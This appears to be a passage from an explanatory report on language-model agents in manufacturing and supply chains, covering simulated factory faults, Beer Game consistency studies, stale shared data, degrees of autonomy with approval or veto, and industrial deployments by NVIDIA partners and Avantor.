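Challenges 8 and 9 are silent faults, in which equipment replies "success" even though the block is not in place or the plate has not arrived. A conventional control program that relies on this reply would carry on. To notice the fault, an agent has to compare the reply with separate evidence, such as a failed inspection or the plate's position. It then has to work out which piece of equipment is at fault and find a way round it.

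### Why the agents went round in circles

In challenge 7, the orchestrator should have detected that plates from the first assembly module kept failing inspection and switched to the second module, which had good blocks of the same types. In eight of ten runs, it alternated between assembly and inspection until time ran out. These runs averaged about 1,050 seconds and 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Even the two successful runs took 258 and 292 actions, when 18 would have been enough for an agent that already had information about the defect.

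The orchestrator may have stayed in the loop because it kept following its instructions, which specified which module handled each type of block and what to do after an inspection. It could see the whole factory, so a lack of information does not explain the loop. The single agent switched modules in all ten runs, and in one it reasoned that the first module might be producing defective blocks. A retry limit in ordinary code, such as "after three failed inspections, use the other module", would probably have broken the loop.

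The conveyor fault reversed the ranking. One clockwise section of the belt reported moving the plate when it had not. The orchestrator, whose own task was mostly routing, sent the plate round the other way in every run. The single agent, which had to handle assembly, inspection and delivery as well as routing, often kept retrying the blocked section and used over a million tokens per run on average. Among the peers, the evidence of the fault was split between the agent that sent the plate and the agent waiting for it, and no agent was responsible for planning a new route across the whole factory.

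The mean solve rates thus depend heavily on the choice of challenges. Two of the three hard challenges involved assembly and only one involved the conveyor. If assembly and conveyor faults were weighted equally, the rates on these three challenges would be 72.5% for both the orchestrator and the peers, and 70% for the single agent. A plant should therefore check which faults it has before choosing an arrangement.

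Live information about the factory seemed to help. When Köhle and colleagues withheld it from the single agent, the mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and the rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%, a difference of only two runs. Without it, the agent had to infer the factory's state from its own past actions and could not tell a broken conveyor from its own mistake. Köhle and colleagues did not repeat this test with the other arrangements, where no agent sees enough to reconstruct the whole state.

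Ten runs are too few to measure reliability. A system that fails one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Over all nine challenges, the orchestrator solved 78 of 90 runs and each of the others solved 84, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the conveyor fault, however, the orchestrator solved all ten runs and the peers solved five, a gap that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

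The experiment also used a simulator instead of real equipment, and the simulator gave the agents each plate's true location. A tracker in a real plant would need independent sensors, because a silent fault would mislead it if it relied on the equipment's own success reports. Köhle and colleagues point out that the central conveyor also put the peers at a disadvantage. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the leading models of late 2026 might avoid some of these loops.

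### A second comparison

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, used stronger models in a larger simulated plant, with 12 work cells in five areas and ten jobs per run. They compared a central agent, a fixed chain of command from plant to area to cell, bidding by the cells, and a holonic arrangement in which cells could refuse work and areas could reroute it. Averaged over three language models and two software frameworks, the results were:

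| Arrangement | Jobs finished (of 10) | Total lateness of finished jobs | Time over energy limit | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent | 9.8 | 250 | 8 | 118 |
| Chain of command | 8.9 | 141 | 31 | 112 |
| Bidding | 9.5 | 148 | 32 | 319 |
| Holonic | 5.2 | 68 | 12 | 93 |

The central agent finished nearly all its jobs and spent the least time over the energy limit, but its jobs were much later. Bidding finished almost as many jobs with far less lateness, but it needed nearly three times as many messages. The holonic arrangement's low lateness figure is misleading because it excludes unfinished jobs, and many of the runs stalled. This arrangement finished nine in ten jobs with Gemini 3 Flash but only about three in ten with GPT-5.4. A plant therefore has to test the arrangement and the model together.

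### Agreement between companies

Agents at different companies have no common manager, so they may have to negotiate. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) compares information sharing with consensus-seeking, in which neighbouring companies try to agree on an order quantity. The comparison used a simulated chain of three companies, with agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

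Before a negotiation, each company's software calculates the company's preferred quantity. If the buyer's figure is 12 and the supplier's is 20, the agents negotiate within that range. The buyer's agent goes first, the two exchange proposals for three rounds, and each then states a final quantity. Without intervention, the agents usually settled near the middle. Buyers tended to hold firm while suppliers gave way, which helps limit the bullwhip effect because the buyer is closer to the final customer.

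With the smaller model, sharing information cut total costs by 92.8% compared with agents that worked alone. Adding a forecasting tool cut the remaining costs by 67.9%, and negotiation then cut what was left by 50.7%. The first reduction is so large mainly because the agents working alone did worse than a simple restocking rule. With both models, negotiation also beat ordering exactly what the forecasting tool recommended, which is more impressive than the first reduction.

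Negotiation also reduced swings in orders, by 33% with the smaller model and 66% with the larger one, compared with sharing information and using a tool. Jannelli and colleagues call the bullwhip effect negligible when their measure is below 1. But a company's orders can still vary more than the demand it receives when the value is below 1, because the measure compares the variation in orders with their average size rather than with the variation in demand.

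The experiments used one demand pattern and settings that made the models nearly deterministic, so they show little about how much the results would vary. All three companies also had the same costs. Real companies have conflicting interests, and a buyer that expects rationing has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Two agents can then agree on a quantity that neither company's customers want. Jannelli and colleagues conclude that such decisions still need to involve a person.

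### When an estimate changes after others have acted

Agents with the same goal can still make a bad plan if the information they share changes. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt observe that anything computed from a snapshot of a factory starts to go out of date immediately. Suppose a machine fails while an urgent job is waiting for it. The job would take two hours on that machine or three on a backup, which first needs special tooling.

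| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The machine fails, and the maintenance agent records a 4-hour repair |
| 10:02 | The scheduling agent moves the job to the backup machine |
| 10:05 | The supply agent buys the tooling for $600, with delivery at 11:00 |
| 10:20 | A technician finds a loose connector, and the maintenance agent changes the estimate to 30 minutes |

With a 4-hour repair, the job would finish at 16:00 on its usual machine and at 14:00 on the backup. At $500 an hour, saving two hours is worth $1,000, so buying the $600 tooling makes sense. With a 30-minute repair, the job could finish at 12:30 on its usual machine. If nobody revises the plan, the job finishes 90 minutes later than necessary and the plant has spent $600 on tooling it didn't need, even though each agent acted sensibly on the estimate it had.

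Common software for building agent systems offers little protection against this. According to *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on shared data, frameworks such as LangGraph and AutoGen have no rules about which agent may change a shared record. They detect conflicts only afterwards, if at all. A plant can let only the maintenance agent change repair estimates, but that would not have helped here, because the change was correct.

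One remedy is a version check. The 4-hour estimate is version 1 and the 30-minute estimate is version 2. Each agent submits its decision with the version number it used, and the system rejects the decision if a newer version exists. If the supply agent had started work at 10:19 and submitted its purchase at 10:21, the check would have stopped it, but it would not have stopped the purchase at 10:05, when version 1 was still current. To deal with earlier decisions, the system has to record which version each one used and alert the agents when a newer version replaces it.

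*CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, explains why standard database methods suit language models poorly. Locking a record stops anyone else from changing it, but agents work slowly, so the others could wait a long time. The usual alternative makes an agent restart its whole task after a conflict. *CoAgent* instead has the agent review its history and redo only the actions that relied on the outdated value. That works well for recalculating a schedule, but repeating a purchase could leave the plant with two sets of tooling. A version check also does not show whether the latest estimate is right.

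Reservations let agents delay their final commitments. The scheduling agent could hold the backup machine until 10:30, and the supply agent could ask the supplier to hold the tooling. When the estimate changes at 10:20, both agents release their reservations and the plant has bought nothing. Reservations need an expiry time, as in PROSA, because otherwise one agent could hold the machine while waiting for the tooling, and another could hold the tooling while waiting for the machine. But any time a reservation kept other jobs off the machine is lost, and reservations offer no protection against changes that come after an agent has confirmed them.

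If the agents have already acted, they can take compensating actions, which are new steps to offset earlier ones. The scheduling agent moves the job back, and the supply agent cancels the tooling, perhaps for a $120 fee. The plant should check that the repaired machine runs before giving up the backup machine, or a second failure could leave the job with no machine. Compensation cannot restore a casting that the backup machine has already cut. It also may not undo the effect on the supplier, who may have ordered more steel or turned away another customer.

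Whether to reserve or buy at once depends on the cost of waiting. Waiting until 10:30 to buy the tooling costs the plant about $208 in lost time if the repair does take 4 hours and the supplier's delivery slips by the same 25 minutes. If the repair is short, waiting saves the $120 cancellation fee, or the full $600 if the supplier does not accept cancellations. The supply agent should therefore wait if the chance of a short repair is above 63% when it can cancel the order, or above 26% when it cannot.

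## Consistency from one run to the next

In the simulated factory described in the last section, a single language-model agent faced the same conveyor fault ten times with the same instructions. It routed the plate around the fault in four runs and failed in six. A plant considering such an agent needs to know both its average success rate and how consistently it behaves from run to run, because in purchasing, one bad run can leave a company with months of surplus stock.

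### Average, consistency and robustness

Suppose a plant tests two purchasing agents ten times each on the same demand spike. The first agent's orders cost $1,000 in every run. The second agent's orders cost $500 in nine runs and $4,000 in the tenth. The second agent has a lower average cost, $850, but is less consistent. A common measure of variation between runs is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) divided by the average. It is 0% for the first agent and 124% for the second.

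Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The ten runs do not measure it, because every run had the same demand spike, instructions and data format. An agent could place the same sensible order in all ten runs and still fail when a supplier renames a column in its stock report.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured these properties separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted research and airline customer-service tasks five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and a model that succeeds half the time scores 0.

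Consistency was modest for every model and had improved much less than accuracy. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Results varied between runs even when the researchers set the models' randomness to zero, where the provider allowed this.

### Ten successes in a row

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it succeeds in all k trials with probability p^k. An agent with a 93% success rate therefore has about a 48% chance (0.93^10) of succeeding ten times in a row.

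*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) contrasts this measure with the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds, which is almost 100% here. The looser measure suits an agent that drafts schedules, if code can check each draft and discard the bad ones. Purchases need the stricter one because every order takes effect.

The formula can be badly wrong when some tasks are harder than others. The single agent in the simulated factory succeeded in 93% of its runs overall. It solved eight of the nine challenges every time, but the conveyor fault only 40% of the time. If those rates are exact, its chance of solving the same challenge ten times in a row is 100% for eight challenges and about 0.01% for the ninth, for an average of 89%. If a plant instead faces ten incidents drawn at random from the nine kinds, the agent's chance of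 handling all ten is again about half. The plant therefore has to decide whether to estimate reliability for one recurring fault or for a mixture.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with models tested 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of trials. Its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was 46.9%, because it solved many tasks almost every time and others rarely. If every task had the same 58.3% success rate, that chance would be about 1 in 50,000. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but had only a 17.6% estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row.

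These results also suggest that newer models can be much more consistent. The older GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of trials, 12 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra, but its estimated rate for 20 successes was 11.8%, a gap of 35 points.

Trials are also not independent when they share a cause of failure. A wrong repair time in the plant's database or a faulty model update may make all ten responses to a breakdown wrong. Shared causes make long runs of both success and failure more likely than the formula predicts.

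A single successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will succeed consistently. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each of 50 tasks five times. 24 tasks passed at least once, but only 12 passed every time.

### Thirty runs of the same Beer Game

A team from Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech tested the consistency of agents that run a whole supply chain by putting language models in all four roles of the Beer Game. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues wrote in an early article for managers, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, that advanced models "overcame the bullwhip effect". The team's technical study of May 2026 looked at repeated runs and found a serious problem.

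Each run lasted 25 weeks. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The team ran each model 30 times with the same demand, instructions and rules:

| Model | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

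For both GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst run cost more than twice the model's average. Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, was the cheapest and most consistent.

The researchers compared the agents with Georgia Tech students, mostly in a 20-week version of the game. The student teams' average cost was $3,207. The best setup, a small Qwen model with a spending cap and information about current customer demand, had a cost of $652, or 80% less. The same model's cost was $728 without either aid, so most of the saving came from the model itself. The model is named Qwen-3 4B in the study's main text but the older Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed results.

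The student average is a poor guide to how a typical team did. The 11 teams' costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735. Without any aids, GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 and Llama 4 Maverick $2,080, less than the average student team but more than the median one. The two models' medians may have been lower than their averages, and they may have been about even with the students in a typical game. The small Qwen model still beat the students easily. The researchers left out one student team that ran up $208,920, which makes the students look better. Even without that team, the students' results varied widely, so extreme results are not unique to software.

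Changing the instructions had uneven effects. The team replaced the goal "minimize total costs" with a more specific one about the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. Costs then fell 44% with GPT-4o mini, an older model. The study's detailed results also show that costs rose 22% with GPT-5 mini and 70% with the small Qwen model, and fell 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, although the study calls the effect on advanced models negligible. Chance could explain some of these changes, but the 70% increase suggests that the small Qwen model is sensitive to wording.

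### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect appears within a single run, whereas agent bullwhip concerns differences between *repeated runs of the same situation*. The team defines it with two ratios. The first compares neighbouring companies in the same week:

variance across runs of a company's order / variance across runs of its customer's order

The second follows one company from week to week:

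variance across runs of next week's order / variance across runs of this week's order

A ratio above 1 means that the differences between runs are growing, either from one company to its supplier or over time. Suppose three runs produce these orders:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, week 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Wholesaler, week 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10.67 |
| Wholesaler, week 11 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 42.67 |

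The first ratio is 16 and the second is 4. A simple formula can produce an ordinary bullwhip effect without any agent bullwhip. The pump dealer that forecasts with a five-week average will exaggerate a spike, but it will place exactly the same orders each time the spike is repeated.

Across the 30 runs of Qwen-3 4B, the differences between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and factory's differed widely. Differences grow over time because an unusual order in, say, week 5 changes the stock and backlog that the agents in that run must respond to in later weeks. Cost feedback during the game did not make the runs converge.

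To separate the agents' part from the customers', the team used the law of total variance:

variance of orders = variance due to demand + average variance due to the agent's decisions

The variance of the agent's orders is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of its average order across demand patterns, and the second is the average variance of its orders when demand is held fixed. Suppose calm weeks and spikes are equally likely. In a calm week the agent orders 90 or 110 pumps, with equal probability, and in a spike it orders 150 or 250, also with equal probability. Its average orders are 100 and 200, so demand contributes a variance of 2,500. The agent's own choices contribute 100 in calm weeks and 2,500 in spikes, an average of 1,300, which is about a third of the total of 3,800. Better demand forecasts could reduce the variance due to demand but would not change the 1,300 due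 to the agent's choices.

In the main experiment, demand was identical in every run, so all the differences between runs came from the agents. The team then tried a game in which customers bought four cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew towards the factory and over time, so agent bullwhip can occur without a demand spike.

A simplified mathematical model in the study helps explain the growth. Each company follows an order-up-to policy, but its target contains a small random error each week. If the retailer's target is five cases too high this week, it orders five too many now and five too few next week. The variance of its orders is therefore twice the variance of the error. The wholesaler amplifies this variation and adds its own error, and so on up the chain. The amplification factor at each step is:

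Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If each of the four companies makes errors with a variance of 1, the variance of their orders is at least 2 at the retailer, 7.2 at the wholesaler, 20.7 at the distributor and 55.9 at the factory. This model assumes that errors are independent and that companies can place negative orders. Language models may not follow the ordering rule it uses, so it shows how small errors can grow but does not predict by how much.

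### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the answer it gives most often. The team did this for every order, first with 10 samples and then with 100. Runs still differed widely, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer gave similar results.

Voting works well when a clear majority of samples agree. If 52% of samples are "order 8" and 48% are "order 16", a vote over 100 samples reduces the share of runs that order 16 only from 48% to about 35%, and the two orders are still eight cases apart. After that week the runs have different stock levels, and the differences can grow as before. In the mathematical model above, halving the variance of every agent's error would halve the variance of the factory's orders, but they would still vary 28 times as much as the retailer's.

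Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most samples share. If the model tends to forget goods already on order, most of the 100 samples will forget them too. The instability comes from both incidental randomness and poor ordering policies, although the team attributes it to the policies alone. With fixed demand and fixed rules, a poor policy without any randomness would produce the same bad result in all 30 runs. Randomness creates the first differences between runs, and a policy that overreacts to backlogs makes them larger.

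Letting copies of a model discuss their answers is no more dependable. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of organising an agent that plays the retailer, with fixed formulas in the other three roles. Discussion between several copies had the lowest cost of the nine methods with DeepSeek-V3, about $19,400, but the highest with GPT-4.1, about $54,700.

### A spending cap and two kinds of training

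A spending cap worked better in the Beer Game study. It limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. The cap needs no training, so a company can also use it with models whose parameters it cannot change. It lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and more than halved the variation between runs.

The other successful remedy was further training by reinforcement learning. The model played simulated games in groups, and the training made it more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than in the rest of the group. All four roles shared one model during training, so it learned from the whole chain's experience. Afterwards, the team gave each role its own copy, which saw only that company's situation. The training games used random demand, whereas the test used the standard jump from four cases to eight, so the model had not memorised the test.

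Finally, the team trained a separate model for each role, using only that role's own costs. The results for Qwen-3 4B were:

| Remedy | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | About $1,240 | 12% | About $1,570 |
| Shared training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |
| Separate training | More than with no training | – | – |

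The cap and shared training made costs about equally consistent in relative terms, since thirty runs are too few to distinguish 12% from 13%. Training also made the whole chain cheaper. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly more.

The study attributes the failure of separate training to the lack of cost information from the rest of the chain, but its own method casts some doubt on this explanation. The team tried several ways of scoring decisions in the shared training, and the best one, which produced the $952 result, scored each agent's orders by that agent's own later costs. The main advantage of shared training may therefore have been a single model that learned from all four roles. Independent companies would still have to pool their experience to train such a model, and competitors may refuse.

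The cap has a different weakness because the team set it using total customer demand over the game, which a real plant does not know before a spike. Customers bought 184 cases in 25 weeks, so the cap, if counted in cases, was 368. A plant that expected four cases a week would forecast 100 and set the cap at 200. That would just cover the jump to eight cases a week and leave 16 cases to rebuild stock. If demand had tripled to 12, customers would have wanted 268 cases, and an agent that only passed on their orders would have reached the cap in week 20. The team acknowledges that a tight limit can block a proper response to a real spike.

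Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with these than with current demand alone. Sharing information about stock and goods on order often made the bullwhip effect worse.

### Newer models and standard formulas

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an independent Beer Game study, supports some of these findings but not the last one. The researchers ran each setup 32 times with models from the DeepSeek and GPT families, including GPT-5, while customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases. All the chains run by a single kind of model showed a bullwhip effect, while a simple formula that tracked recent demand showed no significant one. In these chains, sharing stock and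 backlog information *reduced* the variance of orders with every model. The study measured how orders varied within a chain, so it does not test whether agent bullwhip itself occurs with other models.

Jiang and colleagues also describe their agents as much steadier than people. Without shared information, the average order variance was 31 for GPT-5 and 8,434 for one group of human players. But the medians were about 14 for GPT-5 and 20 for the human group, so a few extreme human results account for nearly all of the difference in averages.

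The models in the May 2026 study were small or have since been superseded, so its figures are weak evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would go wrong. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 recent models in a simulated produce wholesaler. Each model managed purchasing for 90 days, in 18 scenarios with three runs each. A fixed buying rule made an average profit of $6,412, and a more elaborate rule based on the practices of experienced wholesalers made $10,795. Only three models beat the simpler rule on average. Claude Fable 5.2 made $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon made $7,703, and GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749. None of the three beat the rule reliably from run to run.

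These models tended to buy too little, the opposite of the panic buying in the Beer Game. They were also inconsistent within a single run. In 26 cases, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its notes after a shortage that it needed more stock, but it raised its orders in only 3 of them. Bansal and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from saved points in earlier runs. Training again made the model steadier. In a business it had not seen before, it reversed its decisions to protect customers from shortages an average of once per 90-day run, down from 5.8 times before training. Profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance.

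Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, used a standard textbook formula as their comparison. An importer sells about 20 units a week, with a standard deviation of 4, and has to cover four weeks. The formula sets the order-up-to target at average demand over that period plus safety stock:

20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

The safety factor of 1.67 reflects how much more a shortage costs than surplus stock. In 50 scenarios with problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers, GPT-5.4 had lower costs than the formula in 42, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 28 and Grok 4.5 in 21. Each model ran each scenario once, so these results measure how performance varies between situations but not between repeated runs.

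A formula places the same order whenever it receives the same data, so it cannot cause agent bullwhip, but it can still perform poorly when conditions change. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the fixed rule earned an average of $10,051 in normal conditions, but only $4,592 when customers reacted to shortages or a supplier also became unreliable. Language models may be more useful for noticing such changes. The four models in *STOCKTAKE* each identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, although two of them then spent too much on their responses.

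This is another reason to let a language model help with the estimates while a formula sets the order. A wrong or inconsistent estimate would still change the order, so the plant has to repeat its tests on both the estimates and the formula. *SabreAgent* (2026) goes further and uses the language model only to design the ordering policy, before any orders are placed.

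## Degrees of autonomy and what factories have installed

Once a plant knows how well and how consistently an agent performs, it has to decide how much the agent may do without asking anyone. Engineers have graded this kind of permission for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. For factory agents, six degrees are enough. Suppose lathe 4 breaks down and an agent finds that lathe 5 could take its next job:

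| Degree | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports the breakdown and lists the jobs it delays | Nothing changes |
| Recommends | Suggests lathe 5, and the planner enters the move in the MES | Nothing changes |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the move and makes it once the planner accepts | Nothing changes |
| Acts unless vetoed in time | Announces the move and makes it later unless the planner objects | The job moves when the time runs out |
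| Acts within limits and reports | Moves the job at once if, say, no other order slips by more than an hour, and tells the planner | The job moves at once |
| Acts with no routine review | Moves the job at once, and nobody has the task of checking | The job moves at once |

A recommendation and a request for approval both need a person's consent, but the person carries out a recommended change, while the agent carries out an approved one. A planner who has to enter the move by hand may notice that lathe 5 has the wrong fixture, but could miss it when approving the move with one click.

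The biggest step on the scale is from approval to veto, because it reverses what happens when nobody responds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling business agents, cancels an action or puts it on hold if a request for approval times out. Under a veto rule, the action goes ahead unless someone objects.

An agent with no routine review may still have limits and keep a log, but nobody's job includes reading that log.

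The highest degree of autonomy does not require advanced software. The pump plant's ERP system already issues purchase orders for castings by a fixed calculation, and many companies send such orders without anyone reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Its five levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. Ren and colleagues instead grade industrial agents by capability as well as autonomy, from tools that assist an operator to agents that improve themselves. A plant that used such a scale to set permissions might give an agent more freedom simply because a better model had come out.

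### One agent, several degrees

The degree belongs to an action, and one agent usually has several. After a breakdown, the pump plant might allow its scheduling agent to:

- reorder unstarted jobs on the same lathe and report the change;
- move a job to another lathe unless the planner objects within an hour;
- buy $600 of special tooling only after a buyer approves;
- tell a technician that lathe 4 seems ready to restart, but not restart it.

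Neither "autonomous" nor "supervised" describes all four of this agent's actions. Deloitte, which advises companies on such systems, proposes a similar split for supply chains. Its hypothetical agent resequences production or contacts suppliers with advance approval, and refers new or high-risk cases to people. Advance approval for a whole class of actions is a limit, so resequencing and contacting suppliers belong under "acts within limits".

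A major reason to treat actions differently is that the plant can undo some but not others. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that saves changes to a software project, where a programmer can restore the previous version, with one that sends commands to a chemical process. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that approval does not make an action reversible. For example, a casting cut to the wrong size is scrap even if managers approved the job.

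Schedule changes also become harder to reverse as a job's start approaches. An agent can swap two of tomorrow's jobs and swap them back an hour later without wasting any work. Two minutes before the first job starts, the operator has already fitted the tools, and a swap would mean changing them. A plant might therefore let the agent reorder tomorrow's jobs without approval but require approval for changes to the next two hours.

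Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to one-dimensional scales of automation because they imply that more automation must mean less human control, when many devices offer plenty of both. In a factory, a planner who sets the agent's limits, chooses the penalty for moving jobs and can reverse any change may have more influence over the schedule than one who clicks through 300 requests a day. The six degrees are based on who releases each action, which is only one part of control.

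### When the label is misleading

If a planner has approved all 200 of an agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent, or the planner may have stopped reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't show which, but an estimate of the agent's error rate can help. If 2% of its proposals are bad, the chance that all 200 are good is 0.98^200, or less than 2%, so the planner has almost certainly approved some bad ones. The agent still belongs under "acts after approval", since nothing happens until someone approves it. But as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs only a simple approval can pose much the same risk as one that needs none.

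A veto can be just as ineffective if the planner rarely sees a move in time to stop it. Suppose an agent announces each move 10 minutes in advance, while the planner checks the screen every 30 minutes and needs 4 minutes to judge a move. To stop a bad move, the planner must see it within 6 minutes of the announcement, which will happen for about one move in five. For the rest, the agent in effect acts first and reports afterwards. If no planner works the night shift, nobody can veto the moves made during it.

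A 34-minute window would always give the planner enough time. But if the job has to wait and each hour of delay costs $500, that window costs about $283 per move. An alert on the planner's phone could shorten the window. Otherwise, the plant might do better to set tight limits and let the agent act at once.

Even an agent that only informs can set off actions if another agent reads its messages. In the earlier example of the loose connector, the maintenance agent only recorded a repair estimate, but the supply agent spent $600 in response. When software acts on a message without a person in between, the plant should grade the autonomy of the whole chain, from the message to the resulting action.

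### Factory agents built on NVIDIA's blueprint

NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint is a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that directs more specialised agents. Each developer decides which actions an operator must review, so the design has no fixed degree of autonomy.

NVIDIA illustrated the design in November 2026 with a line that assembles circuit boards. When a camera flags a faulty board, one agent inspects it again and another arranges for a robot to carry it to the repair area. A third agent looks for the cause and writes a report recommending a correction. The agents handle the faulty board themselves but only recommend changes to the process that produced it. In this demonstration, NVIDIA showed the robot-fleet agent using simulation software, and developers still have to request early access to the blueprint.

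The Siemens factory in Erlangen is a more concrete example. When a rush order arrives, its agents run the simulations described earlier, so the planner doesn't have to query each system by hand. The agents' role amounts to making a recommendation. NVIDIA says that the complete system "can enable cost savings of up to 20%", wording that would also fit a saving of 2%. It doesn't give a baseline or specify which costs the figure covers.

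In June 2026, NVIDIA named four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy agents based on the blueprint, but by NVIDIA's own description, only Advantech was using its agent in its own factories. Foxconn and Pegatron were using the blueprint to build their agents, and Wistron was adopting it.

Foxconn's system, MoMClaw, runs alongside live production and connects machine signals with hundreds of specialised agents. Plant managers ask it questions and receive answers and action plans. Foxconn projects that it will improve the time needed to find the cause of a problem by 80%, raise labour productivity by 15% and cut machine failure rates by 10%. The cut in failure rates would be hard to confirm, because if a plant has 50 independent breakdowns a year, the count typically varies by about 7 by chance, and a 10% cut would remove only 5.

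Advantech's agent manages heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting "autonomously", which puts it at one of the two highest degrees of autonomy. The company projects a 10% cut in energy use. This is the clearest recent example of an agent acting alone in a working factory, and people can easily reverse its actions, for example by turning the lights back on.

The closest commercial match for breakdowns is a scheduling product that Plataine (2026) launched in June. When a machine becomes unavailable, the software calculates a new plan, sends it to the responsible person for approval and then distributes it. This description comes from the seller's launch announcement, which doesn't name a plant that has measured the benefit.

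Maintenance has the weakest evidence of the three areas. The commercial maintenance product mentioned earlier makes recommendations, and Foxconn's lower failure rate is still a projection. Neither is evidence that a named plant lets an agent issue work orders without approval.

### Supply decisions at Avantor and Renault

The most detailed account of a system in daily use comes from Avantor, which supplies materials to drug makers and research laboratories from 40 distribution centres. It uses software from Aera Technology that combines agents with older machine learning and fixed decision rules. Jared Guckenberger, the company's vice president of global supply chain, described three uses at an industry forum in February 2026, as reported in Logistics Viewpoints' *How Avantor and Aera Technology Are Operationalizing Decision Intelligence* (2026):

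| Task | Trigger | What the software does | Who decides | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move stock between warehouses | A scan twice a week finds slow-moving stock in one place and demand in another | Recommends a move and, once approved, creates the transport order | Planner | Was a mostly manual, monthly exercise |
| Cancel purchase orders | A weekly scan | Emails the supplier and summarises the reply | Buyer | About a week or less, down from two to three weeks |
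| Bring deliveries forward | A predicted shortage | Emails the supplier to request an earlier date and summarises the reply | Buyer, after weighing the costs | Staff used to react to shortages |

The timing of the approval varies. For a stock transfer, the planner decides before anything leaves the system. For a cancellation or an earlier delivery, the software emails the supplier first, and the buyer decides after the supplier answers. The email does not commit Avantor to anything, but a supplier asked to deliver earlier may already have rearranged its production so that it can agree. A plant that copies this design should treat the email as a separate action with its own degree of autonomy.

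Avantor reports that cancelling incoming purchase orders saved $300,000 within one or two weeks, with a small group of users. If Avantor would have sold the goods later anyway, it postponed a purchase and saved only the cost of holding the stock. There is also no clean comparison, since the company, according to Guckenberger, had no earlier system to run in parallel.

There is no baseline partly because the benefit comes from the software making thousands of small decisions that nobody previously had time for. Planners used to consider only the most important items for transfer, because warehouses were reluctant to load trucks for days. Guckenberger had to explain to the warehouses why it made sense to spend $15 on a parcel to avoid losing $1,000 of stock. But the need for planners' approval limits how far this approach can grow, since reviewing 1,000 recommendations at 30 seconds each would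 take more than eight hours.

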